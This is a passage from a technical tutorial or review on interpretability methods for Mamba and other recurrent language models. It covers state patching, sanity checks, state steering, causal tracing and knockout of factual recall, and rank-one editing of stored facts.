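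$$\text{input}_j' = \text{input}_j - \text{output}_i + \text{output}_i^{*},$$

where the star marks the corrupted run. Every other layer still receives layer $i$'s original output.

A convolution tap is the product of one filter weight and the value at one nearby token. Patching taps separately can show whether the layer's own convolution moved a name to the next token or an earlier layer had already moved it. The previous token's tap matters if this layer moved the name, and the current token's tap matters if an earlier layer did.

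### One letter for two quantities

Sharma and colleagues write $h$ for the residual stream, $s$ for the recurrent output, $a$ for the recurrent half of the input projection, $c$ for the input to the state update, $g$ for the output gate and $o$ for the block output. They treat the convolution and the recurrence as a single operation, so they have no letter for the recurrent state and never patch it in their tracing. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do patch it, at a hook named `hook_h` in their code.

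The difference matters when reading their maps. Suppose an experimenter restores $s$ in one layer at the last token of "Michael Jordan". The layer now reads out the clean value at that token, but the state it carries forward still comes from the Pelé prompt. A low score for $s$ at the subject is therefore no evidence against the state as the carrier of the fact. (Sharma and colleagues restore $s$ in ten neighboring layers at a time, so the upper layers of each window do receive partly clean input and write it to their states. That is a side effect, and the score can't separate it from the rest.)

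Notation in other papers adds to the confusion. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) also uses $h$ for the residual stream, but it uses $s$ for the recurrent state. Older work on LSTMs uses $c$ for the memory cell, the part of an LSTM closest to Mamba's state.

Intervention names can also mislead comparisons between architectures, because the same name can refer to different experiments. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, warn that their labels name where they intervened, not the resulting value. Their "delta_zero" sets the step size in Mamba-1 to exactly zero, so the token writes nothing and the state passes through unchanged. In Mamba-2, the same label zeroes only the input-dependent part, before the softplus, and the learned bias still produces an ordinary step size. Likewise, "gate_one" multiplies the output by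 1 in Mamba-2 but by SiLU(1), about 0.73, in Mamba-1.

### Preparing the two runs

The two prompts need to have the same number of tokens and differ only at chosen positions. If the replacement name is one token longer than the original, every later position is off by one, and the state goes through an extra decay and write before the shared text begins.

In one of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's prompts, three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to the office. The second sentence has Lauren and Isaac giving someone a necklace, but it stops before the recipient's name, which should be "Lucas". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso corrupt such prompts in five ways. Three replace the answer's name with a new one, in first, second or third place in the list, and the other two change who appears in the second sentence, so that a different person is missing. Each corruption changes different positions, so they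 plot five separate maps instead of averaging them. The maps cover only the three templates in which the names fall at the same token positions. They also exclude prompts with only two names, which make the task too simple and the results misleading.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, use a synthetic task in which the clean and corrupted prompts align automatically. The prompt lists key-value pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then repeats a key as the query, and the model has to give that key's value. They corrupt one token, the key in the list, and try to restore its information at the key, the value or the query. Each position's role is unambiguous, but the models are small ones that they trained on the task itself.

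Before patching, the experimenter should confirm that the model answers the clean prompt correctly and changes its answer on the corrupted one, because patching tests whether an activation can reduce the difference between the two outputs.

The next choice is whether to restore clean values, which tests sufficiency, or insert corrupted ones, which tests necessity. With a state patch, the two directions are asymmetric because the receiving run determines the decays. A difference that fades within ten tokens in one direction may last longer in the other.

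Saving the values is difficult because fast Mamba implementations compute the whole recurrence in one optimized operation and don't return the intermediate states. To reach the convolution outputs, Arora and colleagues loaded their trained weights into a plain PyTorch version and confirmed that its unpatched performance was the same. The states are also large. Mamba-370m has 48 layers with 2,048 channels each and 16 state numbers per channel, or about 1.6 million numbers per token. At four bytes each, the states for 80 prompts of 20 tokens fill 10 gigabytes, so it is usually better to save only the positions that the experiment will patch.

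### Cutting the run at a boundary

Some experiments process a context, stop, swap the state, and then continue with a shared question. The convolution's stored inputs have to move with the state. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, always keep or drop the two together. They also build the full prompt before splitting it, so that the context and question together are exactly the text the model would see without a split.

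Their appendix describes a bug that can ruin such an experiment without raising an error. Most public implementations of hybrid layers use a restored recurrent state only when the next input is a single token. If the question is fed in as one chunk of several tokens, the code ignores the restored state and starts again from zero. The experiment then appears to show that the state carries no information. Feeding the question one token at a time fixes this, as does changing the chunked computation to accept an initial state.

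Afendulev and colleagues therefore require a test on every model before they record results. They run the question once with the restored state and once with a state of zeros, and take the largest difference in any logit. On one model the difference was 0.0000, which proved that the state had never reached the computation. After they switched to single tokens, it was 12.1. The test has to use the same code path, model class and library version as the real experiment.

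### What runs after the patch

After patching, the experimenter can let the rest of the model run normally, and the score then measures the total effect through every route. Holding some later values at what they were without the patch leaves only the effect through routes that bypass those values.

After a state patch, the experimenter only has to choose whether to hold the layers above fixed, because the patched layer's later decays and writes don't depend on its state. To measure the layer's direct contribution to the answer, the experimenter lets the changed state run forward in that layer but holds the outputs of all higher blocks at their unpatched values. The change can then reach the prediction only through the residual stream at the last token. If the total effect is much larger than this direct effect, most of it passes through the higher layers.

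Sharma and colleagues block routes at a single position. They restore the residual stream at one token and, at that token only, set the recurrent output in every layer back to its corrupted value. The drop in the score measures how much of the effect went through those outputs. They repeat this with the gate and with the block output. But the restored residual stream still feeds the recurrence, so the token still writes to the state and later positions still read what it writes. This doesn't affect the answer at the last token of the prompt, since no position follows, but at the subject someone might wrongly assume that blocking the recurrent output also blocks this route through the state.

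To stop a layer from carrying uncorrupted information forward, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replace the input to its convolution with corrupted values at all positions. The recurrence gets its input from the convolution, so it then receives only corrupted information. As with any patch, this tests only information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts.

An experiment on a transformer shows how much later layers can change a score. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked the model Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30. Raising one neuron's activation just before the answer changed it from 17 to 15. Both numbers start with 1, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit, so it could affect the second digit only through stored values. They then replaced either one attention head's output or the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Both replacements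 restored 17 and had similar immediate effects on the prediction, but their final effects differed by 0.119 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability). When Huang and Liu held the later MLP outputs fixed, the difference fell to 0.0025 nats, which shows that later computation had produced nearly all of it.

The logit difference is the safer default score, and it is best reported with the unnormalized gap. A map made with windows of several layers needs to be labeled with the window's width, because each bright cell marks a group of neighboring layers rather than a single layer.

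### Replacing, adding and nudging

Replacing a value with one from another run requires no theory of how the model represents anything, but it brings along everything else that was true of the other run. Adding a difference of averages is more selective. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared the two at the input to the state update in one layer. For each name in each position of the sentence, they averaged between 50 and 100 saved vectors. To turn "John" into "Mary", they either substituted Mary's average outright or computed

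$$x' = x - \overline{x}_{\text{John}} + \overline{x}_{\text{Mary}}.$$

Substitution worked adequately, but subtracting and adding worked better, giving the new name a higher logit than the old one in more than 95% of cases. This is probably because it keeps whatever the original vector held besides the name, while substitution overwrites the vector with an average over many sentences.

Paulo and colleagues apply the same idea to the recurrent state and call it state steering. They average the state over examples that show a behavior, subtract the average over examples that don't, multiply the difference by a number usually between −3 and 3, and add the result to the state. Steering a transformer usually means adding a vector to the residual stream at every generated token, but for free text, Paulo and colleagues added the state vector only once, at the last token before the response. With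 a vector made from "Use French" and "Write in English" and a multiplier of 0.5, the recurrent model RWKV-v5 responded in French to a request for a story about dogs.

They also steered the state and the residual stream together, in RWKV-v5 and in a version of Mamba-2.8b trained for chat. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate ones. They suggest that changing the residual stream already alters the state, as the update equation predicts. An experimenter who adds vectors at both sites therefore can't assume that the state contributes as much as it does when steered alone. Steering also tests a weaker claim than patching does. It shows that a direction can produce a behavior, possibly at a strength that never occurs in normal text, but the model may not normally rely on that direction.

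The third method, nudging the state along a classifier's gradient, is older than Mamba. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied how an LSTM language model matches a verb to a singular or plural subject when other nouns come in between. They trained small classifiers to predict the verb's number from the network's hidden activations and memory cells. Then they ran the network on a test sentence, stopped after the subject, and moved those values a small step toward the correct label:

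$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5,$$

where $L$ is the classifier's error. The rest of the sentence ran as normal.

Before the nudge, the LSTM scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" in a sentence beginning "An official estimate issued in 2003" (−5.70 against −5.75 on a log scale). After it, "suggests" scored −5.69 and "suggest" −6.44. Over the test set, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. Giulianelli and colleagues call this a strong effect, but the set has only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first gain amounts to three of them. The nonsense sentences are better evidence, with about 18 more correct out of 369. The gain is evidence that the network uses the direction the classifier found, but it isn't a way to build a better model, because the nudge uses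 the right answer. Comparing the nudge with a random one of the same size would have made the evidence stronger, but they compared it only with no nudge.

The effect of the nudge persisted through the sentence and also appeared in the LSTM's gates, which Giulianelli and colleagues had not touched. It could reach the gates because an LSTM computes them partly from its own previous output. A Mamba layer computes its step sizes from the current input alone, so nudging the layer's state can't change them, and an experimenter would have to look for the same effect in the layers above.

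### Checks with known answers

A patching experiment produces numbers even when the code is wrong. These checks have results that the experimenter can predict beforehand:

1. Patch a run with its own saved values. The logits should stay the same, apart from rounding. A failure means that the code saves one thing and overwrites another. A pass is weaker evidence, because a patch that never reaches the model passes too.
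2. Take two prompts with different beginnings and the same ending. At the boundary, swap every layer's state and stored convolution inputs. From there on, the logits should match those of the other prompt. In a pure Mamba model nothing else crosses the boundary, so any mismatch beyond rounding is a bug. (In a hybrid, the KV cache has to move as well.)
3. Replace the restored state with zeros. The logits should change clearly.
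4. Replace the real difference between the runs with a random one of the same size. The answer should move little.

The third check is needed even alongside the second, because in hybrids it catches an error that a common control misses. In that control, the experimenter reassembles the KV cache and the recurrent state from the same context. The model answers normally even when the code has dropped the state, because the KV cache can supply the answer. Afendulev and colleagues warn against relying on this control for that reason. In a pure recurrent model, the error would be obvious because dropping the state would leave the model with no context.

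For the fourth check, the control must match the size of the actual change. Huang and Liu first compared their neuron with 100 random ones whose output weights had the same norm. None of these raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. But they point out that this control doesn't match the size of the change. A neuron with equally large weights may be nearly inactive, so removing it changes almost nothing. In a separate test, they chose a control whose contribution to the residual stream was as large as the target's. Its average effect was about a tenth of the target's (0.060 against 0.636 nats on the original prompts), and it moved the answer in the predicted direction in 20 of 36 trials. So even a good control has a small effect, and the size of an effect is stronger evidence than its direction.

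In a recurrent state, matching the total size isn't enough either, since some state numbers fade within a few tokens and others last for hundreds. A simple solution is to take the real difference and flip the sign of each entry at random. Every entry then keeps its magnitude, and only the pattern changes. (For patches to sets of heads, Jiang and Zhang instead draw random sets with the same number of heads.)

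Another control inserts the state from an unrelated text. *LatentPort* (2026), which transfers the memory of one hybrid model to a larger one, did this with shuffled documents. The state from the correct document beat the shuffled one by 0.948 nats per token, which makes each correct token about 2.6 times as likely on average. The larger model therefore used information specific to the document. But the shuffle replaced everything the first model had handed over, so the result doesn't show that this information was in the recurrent matrices. Supporting a claim about one component requires shuffling only that component.

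### When unrelated states look the same

Skipping a layer because its clean and corrupted states look alike before patching is risky, since recurrent states can look nearly identical even for unrelated sentences. *Lost in State Space* ran unrelated sentences through Mamba-130m, took the recurrent state after the last token, and averaged the 16 state numbers in each channel. The first three values were −0.0024, 0.0045 and −0.0032 for "The cat sat on the mat", and −0.0024, 0.0045 and −0.0033 for "Quantum entanglement defies classical intuition". Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average cosine similarity was 0.9999. A classifier that used these vectors to judge whether sentences were grammatical put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class.

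A patch works on the difference between two states, however, and whatever they share cancels. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9999 differ by

$$\sqrt{2(1-0.9999)} \approx 0.014$$

of that length, or 1.4%. The shared part adds the same amount to the read-out in both runs, given the same $C_t$, and the later weights can learn to ignore a constant. All the information about the sentence may lie in the remaining 1.4%. (This also makes precision important. Rounding a number to the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%, a sizable part of such a difference, so saved states should stay in 32-bit format.)

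The study's own results contradict the idea that these states are empty. A classifier using the same kind of state vector reached 79.0% accuracy on a two-class sentiment task, though in a single training run. High cosine similarity also occurs in the transformer RoBERTa, whose summary vector scored 0.9985 on a set of sentence pairs, compared with 0.9992 for Mamba's state, and still supported 82.8% accuracy on the sentiment task. The study contrasts the state with the average of Mamba's token outputs, whose similarity was only 0.453 across ten sentences. Most of that contrast disappears on the larger set of sentence pairs, where the average's similarity was 0.9966.

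The numbers don't transfer easily to other models because they come from one small model and a layer that the study doesn't identify. The study reports 2,048 channels per layer, but Jiang and Zhang list 1,536 for Mamba-130m and 2,048 for Mamba-370m. The averaging may also create part of the similarity. $B_t$ sets the direction of each token's write across the 16 state numbers, and averaging discards that direction. Two states that hold the same input values written in different directions could therefore look identical after averaging.

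Larger models plausibly have the shared component too, since every sentence passes through the same weights, but the figure of 0.9999 may not hold for them. An experimenter should keep all 16 numbers per channel and subtract the average state over many unrelated prompts before comparing states. Even then, a small difference is no reason to skip patching a layer, because the logits after a patch show directly whether the difference matters.

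## Locating where Mamba recalls a fact

Most of the evidence on how recurrent models recall facts from their weights comes from two studies. In a paper released in April 2024, Sharma and colleagues traced facts through Mamba-2.8b and ran the same experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut links between tokens in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and several transformers. The studies agree on roughly which layers bring the subject's information to the end of the prompt, but disagree about whether an experimenter can cleanly cut the link between two tokens in Mamba.

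### The transformer result

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the subject in 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

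Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Later work added a step for the relation, the part of the prompt that specifies which attribute to recall (such as "professionally played"). *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) summarizes the fuller account, in which MLPs enrich the subject's vector with attributes, the relation words pass on their information in early layers, and the last token extracts the right attribute from the subject in the middle to upper layers.

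Mamba has no MLPs, so Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether some other part of the block does their job.

### Two sites in Mamba-2.8b

They took 400 facts covering six relations: the city a place is in, a country's capital, a person's occupation, an athlete's sport, a company's headquarters and the maker of a product. For each fact, they drew another subject at random from the same relation, with a different answer, and used it in the corrupted prompt. (Their description of the sampling doesn't mention matching the number of tokens in the two names. Anyone repeating the experiment should either match them or align positions by role, such as "last token of the subject".)

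They first restored the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. Restoration had strong effects at two sites. The late site is at the prompt's last token in the upper layers. A strong effect is expected there because the restored vector already contains most of the clean computation, and in the top layer the score has to be 1. The early site is at the subject's last token in the early-middle layers, where Meng and colleagues also found it in GPT-2 XL.

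A high score at the early site could mean that the restored vector already contains "basketball", or that it only identifies Michael Jordan and higher layers still have to look up the sport. Restoring the vector would repair the answer in both cases.

Next they restored the block output, the output gate and the recurrent output separately, in windows of ten layers, because restoring a single layer in Pythia produced hardly any visible pattern. Mamba-2.8b has 64 layers and Pythia-2.8b has 32, so a ten-layer window covers 16% of Mamba and 31% of Pythia, which blurs the Pythia maps more.

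| Component restored | Subject's last token, early-middle layers | Prompt's last token, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba block output | Strong | Strong |
| Mamba recurrent output | Weak | Strong |
| Mamba output gate | Very weak, but stronger than at the late site | Weaker still |
| Transformer MLP output | Strong | Weak |

The recurrent output behaves like attention in a GPT model. But no component of the Mamba block has a strong effect at the early site and a weak one at the late site, as transformer MLPs do. The gate comes closest, but its effects are so small that a different metric could lead to a different conclusion.

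The structure of the block may explain part of this. Mamba multiplies the recurrent output by the gate, whereas a transformer adds its attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream one after the other. Suppose both factors are 2 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, so the products are 4 and 1. Restoring either factor alone raises the product to 2, which recovers a third of the difference. Restoring both recovers all of it, including a third that appears only when they are restored together. Restoring the factors one at a time can therefore make each look less important than it is.

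The same arithmetic undercuts one of the paper's arguments about the output projection, the matrix that turns the product into the block output. Sharma and colleagues subtract the effects of the recurrent output and the gate from the effect of the block output, find that something remains at the early site, and credit it to the projection. But the example also leaves a remainder, a third of the gap, and it has no projection at all. The projection is linear and has the same weights in both runs, so an interaction between the two factors would produce such a remainder whatever the projection stores. (Their editing experiments are separate evidence about this matrix.)

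### Severing one path at a time

Sharma and colleagues adapted the route-blocking experiment from Meng and colleagues. It shows how much processing the subject's vector still needs at a given depth. At the subject's last token, they copied the residual stream from the Jordan run into the Pelé run after one layer, such as layer 10. In every later layer, they then held either the recurrent output, the gate or the block output at its Pelé value and measured how far the score fell.

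If the vector at layer 10 only identifies Jordan, the layers above still have to add facts about him, and blocking their contribution should lower the score. Blocking should make little difference if the vector already contains all the information used at later positions, because the recurrent state can still carry that information forward.

For vectors restored below layers 27 to 28, blocking the gate, the recurrent output or the block output lowered the score substantially. The block output had the largest effect and the recurrent output the smallest. For vectors restored above those layers, the effects were much smaller. Mamba therefore seems to finish most of its processing of the subject's vector a little before the middle of the network, which supports the lookup explanation for the lowest layers.

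They take the large effect of the block output as a sign that the output projection is important at this stage. But blocking the block output also blocks the other two, so it should do the most damage no matter where the knowledge is stored.

In GPT-2 XL, the corresponding experiment separated the roles of MLPs and attention more clearly. Meng and colleagues found that blocking the MLPs removed the effect of the lowest layers, while blocking attention did not. Restoring and blocking can also give different results within a single model. In the transformer GPT-J, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect, but blocking attention there didn't shift the curve. Mamba's recurrent output shows the opposite pattern. Restoring it at the subject does little, but blocking it lowers the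 score, so the finding that recurrent outputs matter only at the late site holds only for restoring them.

Restoring the residual stream at the prompt's last token has a negligible effect up to layer 46, after which the score jumps to 1. Restoring it at the subject's last token stops having an effect at about the same depth, because the relevant information about the subject has already reached later positions. Sharma and colleagues found this division between layers sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

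Blocking the recurrent output or the block output at the last token lowers the score in layers 47 to 50. The drop must come from what those layers compute with the restored vector itself. It can't come from "basketball" being retrieved from the subject at this point, because in the patched run the states of those layers still come from the Pelé prompt and contain no information about Jordan.

Another of their experiments tested how simple the model's computation is from the enriched subject to the answer. They replaced that whole computation with one linear map plus a constant, estimated from five examples per relation. This gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models it did badly on relations with many possible answers. The two architectures look alike here too, though a linear map doesn't capture this computation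 for most relations.

### Why attention knockout leaks

Tracing with swapped subjects can't show how the relation words affect the answer, because "professionally played" is the same in both prompts. To study this in transformers, researchers use attention knockout. They set the attention weight from one token to another to zero in a few layers and check whether the right answer becomes less likely.

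Mamba seems to allow the same intervention. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) treat the weights in the unrolled recurrence, $C_t\,(A_t \cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j$, as a hidden attention matrix for each channel. Setting one weight to zero removes the term that $x_j$ adds to the output at position $t$.

The short convolution, which spans four tokens in Mamba-2.8b, has already mixed token $j$'s input to the recurrent path into $x_{j+1}$, $x_{j+2}$ and $x_{j+3}$, so removing one term leaves those three contributions in place.

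A token's contributions to later positions are also hard to subtract, because the SiLU follows the convolution and the amount to subtract depends on what other tokens contribute. Suppose token $j$ and its neighbor each contribute 1 to the sum at the next position. SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76, so token $j$ would produce 0.73 by itself, but removing it from the pair lowers the result by 1.03.

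Sharma and colleagues subtracted only the direct term and found that Mamba-2.8b could often still use the supposedly removed token in copying tasks and factual recall.

### Replacing a token's input with an average

They settled for a blunter intervention, replacing the input to the convolution at a chosen token with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, again in windows of ten layers. This keeps information specific to that token out of the convolution and the state in those layers. They did this for 700 facts from the same six relations and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

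Replacing the non-subject tokens in early-middle layers lowered that probability by up to 50%. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that Mamba uses those layers to pass on information about the relation the prompt asks about.

Replacing all the subject's tokens did the most damage in the earliest layers, where the model has to put a name together from its pieces, and in layers 43 to 48, where the traces show information moving from the subject to the end of the prompt. This result is better evidence of a transfer through the recurrence than the result of blocking outputs at the last token, because replacing the subject's tokens removes the information at its source.

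Replacing only the subject's last token had its clearest early effect around layers 20 to 21. When the token was replaced in the first layers, the model could partly compensate later. Sharma and colleagues infer that Mamba normally recognizes the whole name by about layer 20, when it begins to recall facts about the subject. Above layer 30, the curve followed the one for the whole subject but was shallower, perhaps because the last token often isn't the informative one. For example, the tokenizer splits "Eiffel Tower" into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", and "Tower" could belong to many names.

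Some of the damage behind the 50% figure for non-subject tokens could come from lost subject information rather than missing relation information, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss. Giving "professionally" and "played" an average input also changes their step sizes, which affect how much of "Jordan" the state retains. Holding the step sizes at their original values during the replacement would separate the two effects, but the implementation would be slower.

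Sharma and colleagues note another limit of the intervention. It hides a token from every later position, so it also changes all the positions between that token and the end. They therefore make no strong claim about the last token's role, although attention knockout had supported such a claim in GPT models.

### Cutting one link with Mamba Knockout

Endy and colleagues returned to the direct approach. In each layer of a nine-layer window, they set the hidden-attention weight between one source token and the last token to zero, leaving the source visible to every other position. Their printed formula swaps the two positions, taking $B$ from the later token and $C$ from the earlier one. Ali and colleagues give the correct version for use in code. The operation is more natural in Mamba-2, because its recurrence can be written exactly as masked linear attention, but the standard implementation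 never builds the attention matrix, so Endy and colleagues had to rewrite the layer to build it.

They tested 672 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model in their main comparison completed correctly. The patterns were much the same when they tested each model on all the prompts it answered correctly, whether or not the other models did.

Blocking information from the subject to the last token in late-intermediate layers lowered the probability of the right answer in every model tested: Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 at several sizes, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The sensitive band lay about 70% of the way up the network. In Mamba-2.8b that is layer 45, within the 43 to 48 that Sharma and colleagues had found with another method and dataset, and this agreement is the strongest result in the two papers. Endy and colleagues label a window by its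 first layer, so their band sits a few layers higher than its label.

The other source tokens gave less uniform results:

| Source cut off from the last token | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Falls in late-intermediate layers | Same | Same |
| Relation | Falls in later layers, then rises sharply | Falls in later layers, then rises | Falls most in the earliest layers |
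| Last token itself | Rises sharply in the final layers | No comparable effect | Little effect |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Falls |

The relation row may be compatible with the earlier study, where non-subject tokens mattered in the early-middle layers, because the two interventions cut different links. Replacing a token's input cuts it off from all later tokens, while Mamba Knockout cuts it off only from the last one. Mamba could combine the relation words with one another in the lower layers and pass the result to the last token in higher layers, which would produce both findings. If so, Mamba handles the relation less like a transformer than Sharma and colleagues concluded, because in GPT-2 the last token depends directly on those words in the earliest layers.

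When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token in Mamba-1 from reading its own write in the final nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. When they blocked one layer at a time, only the last layer produced the effect. They describe the result as surprising and don't explain it. It may have nothing to do with facts. The model already ranked the right answer first on all these prompts, so a change that only made it more confident in its top guess would have the same effect. Running the test on prompts that the model gets wrong would show whether the block raises the probability of the right answer or of whichever answer the model ranks first.

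Endy and colleagues also sorted each layer's channels by their learned decay. Removing the subject's contribution from only the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as removing it from all channels, while removing it from the fastest third changed little. The update equation predicts this, since a fast-decaying channel has usually lost the subject's contribution by the last token. However, they sorted by the learned decay parameter alone, and a channel ranked as slow can still decay quickly if its step sizes are large. Endy and colleagues call the analysis correlational.

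Using a fixed window size makes some comparisons between models unreliable. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest Mamba models. Endy and colleagues found that these models seemed much more fragile than the larger ones with this window, but not with smaller windows. They recommend using smaller windows for smaller models.

### Whether the newer method removes the old obstacle

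Replying to Sharma and colleagues, Endy and colleagues say that a "straightforward and natural implementation" reproduces what attention knockout shows in transformers. This is a reasonable defense of the method's usefulness, but it doesn't address the leak. Their matrix starts after the convolution and the SiLU, as does the term that Sharma and colleagues subtracted, and subtracting that term didn't fully hide the token.

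The gap can be large, as in their own example, "Beats Music is owned by". If each word is one token, the last token's convolution covers "Music", "is", "owned" and "by". After the knockout, the last token no longer receives information from the subject's positions through the state. But information from "Music" still reaches the last token through that token's own convolution, and through the convolutions of "is" and "owned", whose links to the last token remain. In a prompt with ten words between the subject and the end, much less would get through within the same layer. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover the convolution, but they wrongly list it among operations that work on each token independently.

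| | Average input (Sharma and colleagues) | Mamba Knockout (Endy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that lose the token | All later ones | Only the chosen reader |
| Route through the convolution | Blocked | Open |
| Decay at the token in that layer | Changes | Stays the same |
| Value used instead | An average input | Zero |

Mamba Knockout thus resolves the objection about intermediate positions but not the one about the convolution. A drop after a knockout is good evidence that the model uses the link through the state. If there is no drop, the token may still matter, because its information could have arrived through the convolution. This leak can't explain why both methods find the same band for the subject, since the older one also blocks the convolution.

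An exact cut seems possible, though neither study reports trying it. The experimenter would run the layer's convolution and recurrence a second time with the source token's input replaced, then use the new output at the reading position and the original outputs everywhere else. The second pass recomputes the SiLU's result, so the experimenter would not need to divide it among its inputs. Keeping the original step sizes, $B$ and $C$ in that pass would also prevent the replacement from changing how older context decays. The method would require an extra pass for each link and layer. Information that lower layers had already moved to other tokens would still get through, as it does in transformers.

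### Later work on other models

The contrast between Mamba and transformers applies mainly to GPT-style models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to factual recall than the MLPs do. Like Mamba, some transformers may therefore lack a component with the specialized role that MLPs play at the early site in GPT-style models.

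Sharma and colleagues speculated that the two sites come from the task of predicting text from left to right, whatever the architecture, since the model can first recognize the subject at the end of its name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) weakens this explanation by reporting the same two sites in ordinary language models and in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens and don't have to work from left to right. The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, so left-to-right prediction may strengthen the pattern, but it doesn't appear to be necessary for it.

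Nobody seems to have repeated the tracing of stored facts in other recurrent models. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) review work that locates factual recall in such models and name only Sharma and colleagues and Endy and colleagues. In their own work on hybrids, they cut off Qwen3.5-9B after successive layers and found that its average score on six knowledge-focused benchmarks rose gradually with depth. This doesn't test the two sites, because the benchmarks also require reasoning and removing all later layers is a much cruder intervention than a patch.

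Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) used a closer method in *The Key Handoff*, patching the residual stream in twelve models, including several hybrids, but the facts were in the prompt rather than in the weights. *Towards Universality* (2024) extended a comparison of Mamba and Pythia to RWKV, another recurrent architecture, and found nearly as much similarity, but it compared learned features and didn't trace how any fact moves through the model. Endy and colleagues' knockouts on Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba support the late transfer from the subject to the last token. The evidence for the early site, and for the finding that no single component specializes in it, still comes from one Mamba-1 model and six relations.

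## Editing a fact with a rank-one weight change

Tracing in Mamba-2.8b found no single component that handles factual lookup at the subject's last token, so it doesn't establish which weights to edit to change the model's answer. Rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, changes one weight matrix in one layer. After an edit, the model might complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". Ideally, it would give the new answer however the prompt is worded and still answer correctly about Joe Biden.

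### A weight matrix as a store of keys and values

ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ as a store that returns a value $Wk$ for every input, or key, $k$. (These are not the keys and values of attention.) Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that reach the matrix in ordinary text, and the columns of $V$ the values it should return. There are far more keys than the matrix has columns, so it can't return every value exactly. Meng and colleagues assume that training minimized the total squared error, $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$, which means that $W$ satisfies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$.

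To insert a new pair $(k, v)$, they minimize the same error on condition that the new matrix $\hat W$ returns exactly $v$ for $k$. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for that condition, the minimum satisfies $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$. Writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top, \qquad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top.$$

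The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. The condition $\hat W k = v$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

$C$ is the covariance of the keys without the mean subtracted, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. It can be a sum or an average, because multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the edit. The formula holds even if the trained matrix isn't the least-squares optimum, because minimizing $\lVert(\hat W - W)K\rVert^2$, the total squared change in the matrix's outputs on ordinary text, under the same condition gives the same formula.

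For any other key $q$, the output moves by $v - Wk$ times the fraction $q^\top C^{-1}k \,/\, k^\top C^{-1}k$. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, with $k = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$. Before the edit, the matrix returns every key unchanged. The difference $v - Wk$ is $(-1,1)$, and the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(1,0)$ now gives $(0,1)$, as intended, and $(0,1)$ still gives $(0,1)$. But $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a dot product of 0.6 with the edited key, so its output moves by 0.6 times $(-1,1)$, from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. In the same way, editing a fact about one subject partly applies the new fact to subjects with similar keys.

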